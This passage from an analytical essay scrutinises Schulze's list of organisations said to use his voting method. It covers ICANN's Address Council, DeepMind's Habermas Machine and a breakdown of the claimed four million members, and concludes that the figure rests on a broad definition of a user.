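The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the internet's domain names and numerical addresses. Schulze says that ICANN adopted the method in March 2017 to elect its own board and the board of its Address Supporting Organization. The rule he cites is narrower, since it comes from the operating procedures of that organization's Address Council, which has 15 members and fills two seats on ICANN's board. Other bodies choose the remaining directors.

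The method suits the council's task better than it suited Wikimedia's. The council fills one seat at a time, and its members can be expected to know all the candidates. But ties are more likely in a group of 15. If everyone ranks all the candidates, only eight winning margins are possible, from 8–7 to 15–0, so equally strong links are common.

The council reportedly stopped using the method in 2023, and Schulze cites a copy of the counting rule from June of that year. The date doesn't show whether ties, complexity or a general revision of the procedures led to the change, so this case is weak evidence against the rule. However, ICANN should no longer be counted as a current user.

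### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method to help small groups find a statement that their members can accept. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described the system in 2024. Each participant writes an opinion on a question, and a language model drafts many group statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings to select the best ones. The participants then rank the selected drafts themselves, criticise the winner and choose among revised versions. Resistance to clones is useful here because drafts by one model can resemble one another. However, the first round depends on predicted rankings. If the predictions are wrong for one participant in a group of five, a fifth of the ballots are wrong, and the group may never see a draft it would have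 preferred.

### Are there really four million members?

The membership figures Schulze gives for individual organisations add up to about 3.87 million. He gives no figure for many smaller organisations, whose members could account for the rest of the four million. The 3.87 million doesn't include the populations of Paris, Turin and the other towns.

| Basis for the entry | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|
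| Swedish organisations that use VoteIT | 2,250,000 | 58% |
| Computing and engineering societies that use the method in conference reviewing | 666,000 | 17% |
| Podemos | 520,000 | 13% |
| Five Star Movement | 120,000 | 3% |
| Google staff | 85,000 | 2% |
| All others with a stated size | 228,000 | 6% |

VoteIT, a Swedish program for running meetings online, accounts for 34 of the entries on Schulze's list, including trade unions, the Swedish Kennel Club, the Scouts and a national federation of student unions. The program also offers other ways of counting votes. The list doesn't show whether the program applies the Schulze method by default, in which case an association may have used it many times without deciding to, or whether a meeting has to select it, in which case some of the 34 may never have used it. Many decisions at annual meetings are also choices between yes and no, where the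 method gives the same result as a show of hands.

Even where a meeting uses the method, the organisation's members may not be voting. Large associations usually decide through delegates, so a congress of a few hundred people can add several hundred thousand members to the total. People who belong to two of the organisations are also counted twice. A Swedish nurse, for example, could easily belong to both a trade union and the Swedish Tourist Association.

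The gap between members and voters is wider in conference reviewing. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers contributes 486,000 members, but only a small committee of reviewers ranks the papers for a conference. The reviewers can use the rankings to guide a discussion without treating the result as final. Schulze adds that the institute uses the method to elect conference chairs, a more ordinary use that still doesn't involve the whole membership.

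In 2017, Schulze counted more than 60 organisations with over 700,000 "eligible members", about 600,000 of them in Podemos and the Five Star Movement. By 2026, he had dropped the word "eligible". About three million of the 3.3 million members added since 2017 are VoteIT's users, members of the reviewing societies and Google's staff, and he gave no membership figures for any of these groups in the earlier draft. Most of the apparent growth could therefore come from a broader definition of a user.

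Some of the evidence is also old. The entry for Google relies on a 2015 account of an internal voting experiment, and the claim that MTV uses the method to choose music videos relies on two sources from 2008. Either company may have stopped using the method years ago without announcing it.

At least two prominent organisations, Wikimedia and reportedly the Address Council, have stopped using the method, and Valencian Podemos has counted an important vote another way. Schulze writes about Wikimedia's elections in the past tense. Three organisations in his 2017 draft are missing from the 2026 list: the Free Software Foundation Europe, the German Association of Pediatricians, and Software in the Public Interest, a non-profit that supports free-software projects. Schulze had dated Software in the Public Interest's adoption to January 2003, five months before Debian's. The omissions don't prove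 that the three organisations abandoned the method, and nobody has checked all 200 current entries, so the number of lapsed uses is unknown.

A stricter count would include only organisations whose own rules require the method or that have published a recent result. Leaving out the first five rows of the table and Wikimedia's 43,000 voters leaves about 185,000 members with a stated affiliation. This figure is rough because it omits organisations of unstated size and the local groups of Podemos and the Five Star Movement that did use the method, but still includes some organisations that rely on LiquidFeedback.

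Schulze also claims that his method is more widespread than all other Condorcet methods combined. This could be true even on the stricter count, since Debian and many other software projects have the method in their written rules. Testing the claim would require counting the users of ranked pairs, minimax and the other Condorcet methods by the same standard, including every group whose voting software offers one of them.
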